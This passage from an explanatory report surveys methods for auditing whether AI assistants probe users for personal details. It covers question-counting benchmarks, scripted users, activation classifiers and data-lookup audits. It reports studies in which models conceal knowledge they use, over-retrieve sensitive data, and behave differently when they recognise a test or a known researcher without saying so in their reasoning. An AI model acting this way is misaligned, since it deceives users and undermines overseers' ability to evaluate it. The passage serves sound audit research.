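Benchmarks already measure unnecessary questions, but mainly because they waste the user's time. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts how often a model asks at least one more clarifying question when it already has everything it needs. This measure would catch some probing, since in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, 54.1% of the chatbots told to ask openly for personal details dealt with the user's request first and then asked. It would miss a personal question asked earlier, while the model still had something to clarify.

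*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, marks a question as unnecessary if the task description already contains the answer. A request for the user's birthday could pass this test, because few task descriptions mention one. A benchmark for detecting probing would also have to check whether the task needs the information.

With scripted users, researchers can count exactly what each question reveals. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a language model played users who had left out details of what they wanted, and another model checked 667 answers to each of two trained assistants. Each answer revealed an average of 1.06 hidden details to the assistant trained on patient users and 0.74 to the one trained on impatient users.

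The assistants got nearly all of these details by asking. The simulated users volunteered only 1% to 3% of them, because they were told to answer only what the assistant asked. Real people volunteer far more, so an audit with simulated users like these would tend to understate how much an assistant learns in total, though it would show clearly how much the assistant learns by asking.

Auditors can also run scripted users on real products. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used browser automation software to hold conversations with companion apps, most of which offer no other way to automate access. Because these apps often treat new accounts differently, each scripted user first chatted about family, work and hobbies to build up a history. A test for probing could use the same method, but it would need a different baseline because companion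 apps are partly meant to get to know their users.

Questions that serve both the user and the company are the hardest to classify. Zhan's chatbots asked "Where do you live?" and then "Which specific city or area?", a follow-up that would have been reasonable from an assistant looking for a nearby clinic. An assistant could also choose the most revealing of several equally helpful questions, so that no single question would look out of place. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare each question with the least revealing one that would have been just as helpful.

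### Reading the user model directly

An auditor with access to the assistant's internals could look for its model of the user in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a simple classifier trained to predict something about the user from these numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used such classifiers to show people what Meta's Llama-2-Chat had inferred about their age, gender, education and social status, and let them change those inferences.

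The classifiers were right 94% to 98% of the time, but this does not show that they were reading a user model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained similar classifiers on nothing but the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, with no language model involved:

| Attribute | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
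| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Social status | 97% | 96% |

Language models had written these conversations while playing users of a given age or gender, and they probably exaggerated the differences. When the researchers trained the wording classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its accuracy for gender fell to 76%.

Obvious cues cause a similar problem. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, reached 100% accuracy with classifiers trained on messages in which users introduced themselves. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested the same approach on natural conversations. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives every group equal weight, fell from 0.98 or 0.99 on obvious cues to between 0.39 and 0.43.

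Holmov and colleagues did better by training on the model's own answers to questions about the user. After each natural conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions, then compressed its activations into a short list of numbers from which they could recover its answers. With this method, macro-F1 on natural conversations was 0.66 to 0.68. This score measures how well the method recovers the model's answers, which may be wrong about the user.

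Their method also lets an auditor test whether a belief about the user affects an assistant's answers. When the researchers changed Llama 3.1's belief about a user attribute, its answers about that attribute changed in 78% of cases. Answers about other attributes changed in 37%, so the edit was far from precise. When they edited the model to represent users as well-meaning, it refused 62% of harmful requests instead of 98%. An auditor could use the method to change an assistant's belief about a user's income and check whether its questions or recommendations change. So far, the researchers have tested it only on three fairly small open models. Auditing a commercial assistant this way would require the company's cooperation.

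Asking the assistant what it knows is less reliable than examining its activations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Kimi K2.6 tried to infer users' characteristics from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Classifiers trained on the activations of two other models generally beat this baseline in some of the later layers. The comparison is imperfect because it involves different models, but activations may contain information that a model wouldn't provide when asked.

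A model can also deny having information it uses. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give advice that fitted a user of one gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The most successful way to expose the secret was to write the start of a confession as if the model had written it and have the model continue, which requires no access to activations. Methods that read activations also helped, but less. However, the models had learned the gender in training, and a model might use a different way to hide something it inferred during a conversation.

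Reading activations could also show when an assistant learns something. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small Llama model's internal estimate of the user's age adjusted within one or two turns after a new person took over the conversation. An auditor could look for questions that are followed by a sharper estimate of an irrelevant attribute.

### Assistants that don't need to ask

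Counting an assistant's questions can't detect one that learns without asking any. Donated ChatGPT histories show that people reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary requests. An assistant with access to email, calendars and files can also look things up. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) audits such lookups by comparing the data an assistant retrieves with the minimum that reviewers had decided the task required. It finds that assistants often retrieve sensitive information they don't need, and that an auditor who reads only the final response will miss this.

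The same scoring method could apply to these searches. If an assistant opens a medical letter to find a dentist's phone number, the auditor can score what the letter reveals as if the assistant had asked for it. But if the assistant infers something from what the user has already typed, there is no search to score, and the auditor would need the activations, the company's stored notes, or evidence that the inference changed the assistant's behaviour.

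### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant might also behave differently when it recognises an auditor's scripted user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, gave Claude models the names, jobs and email addresses of 280 real or invented people. The models behaved differently with well-known AI researchers. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 percentage points. Claude was also 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

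These changes were not obviously harmful, and the researchers did not measure whether the models asked different questions. But an audit with invented names could miss an assistant that behaves differently with particular real people. Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed their behaviour but mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 2% of cases.

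Activations may reveal some of what a model's reasoning leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe Claude's activations in words. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, it never said so. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

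The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than specific claims. The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested. The percentages could still help an auditor choose scripts that look less like a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same in every case.

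Auditors can also check real conversations, where an assistant that behaves well only in tests should ask more unnecessary questions. If it asked them in 15% of turns with scripted users and 20% with real ones, about 2,200 turns of each kind would be enough to detect the difference 90% of the time, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a false alarm. The auditor would have to match the two groups by task, because real users bring problems that no script includes, some of which require more personal questions.
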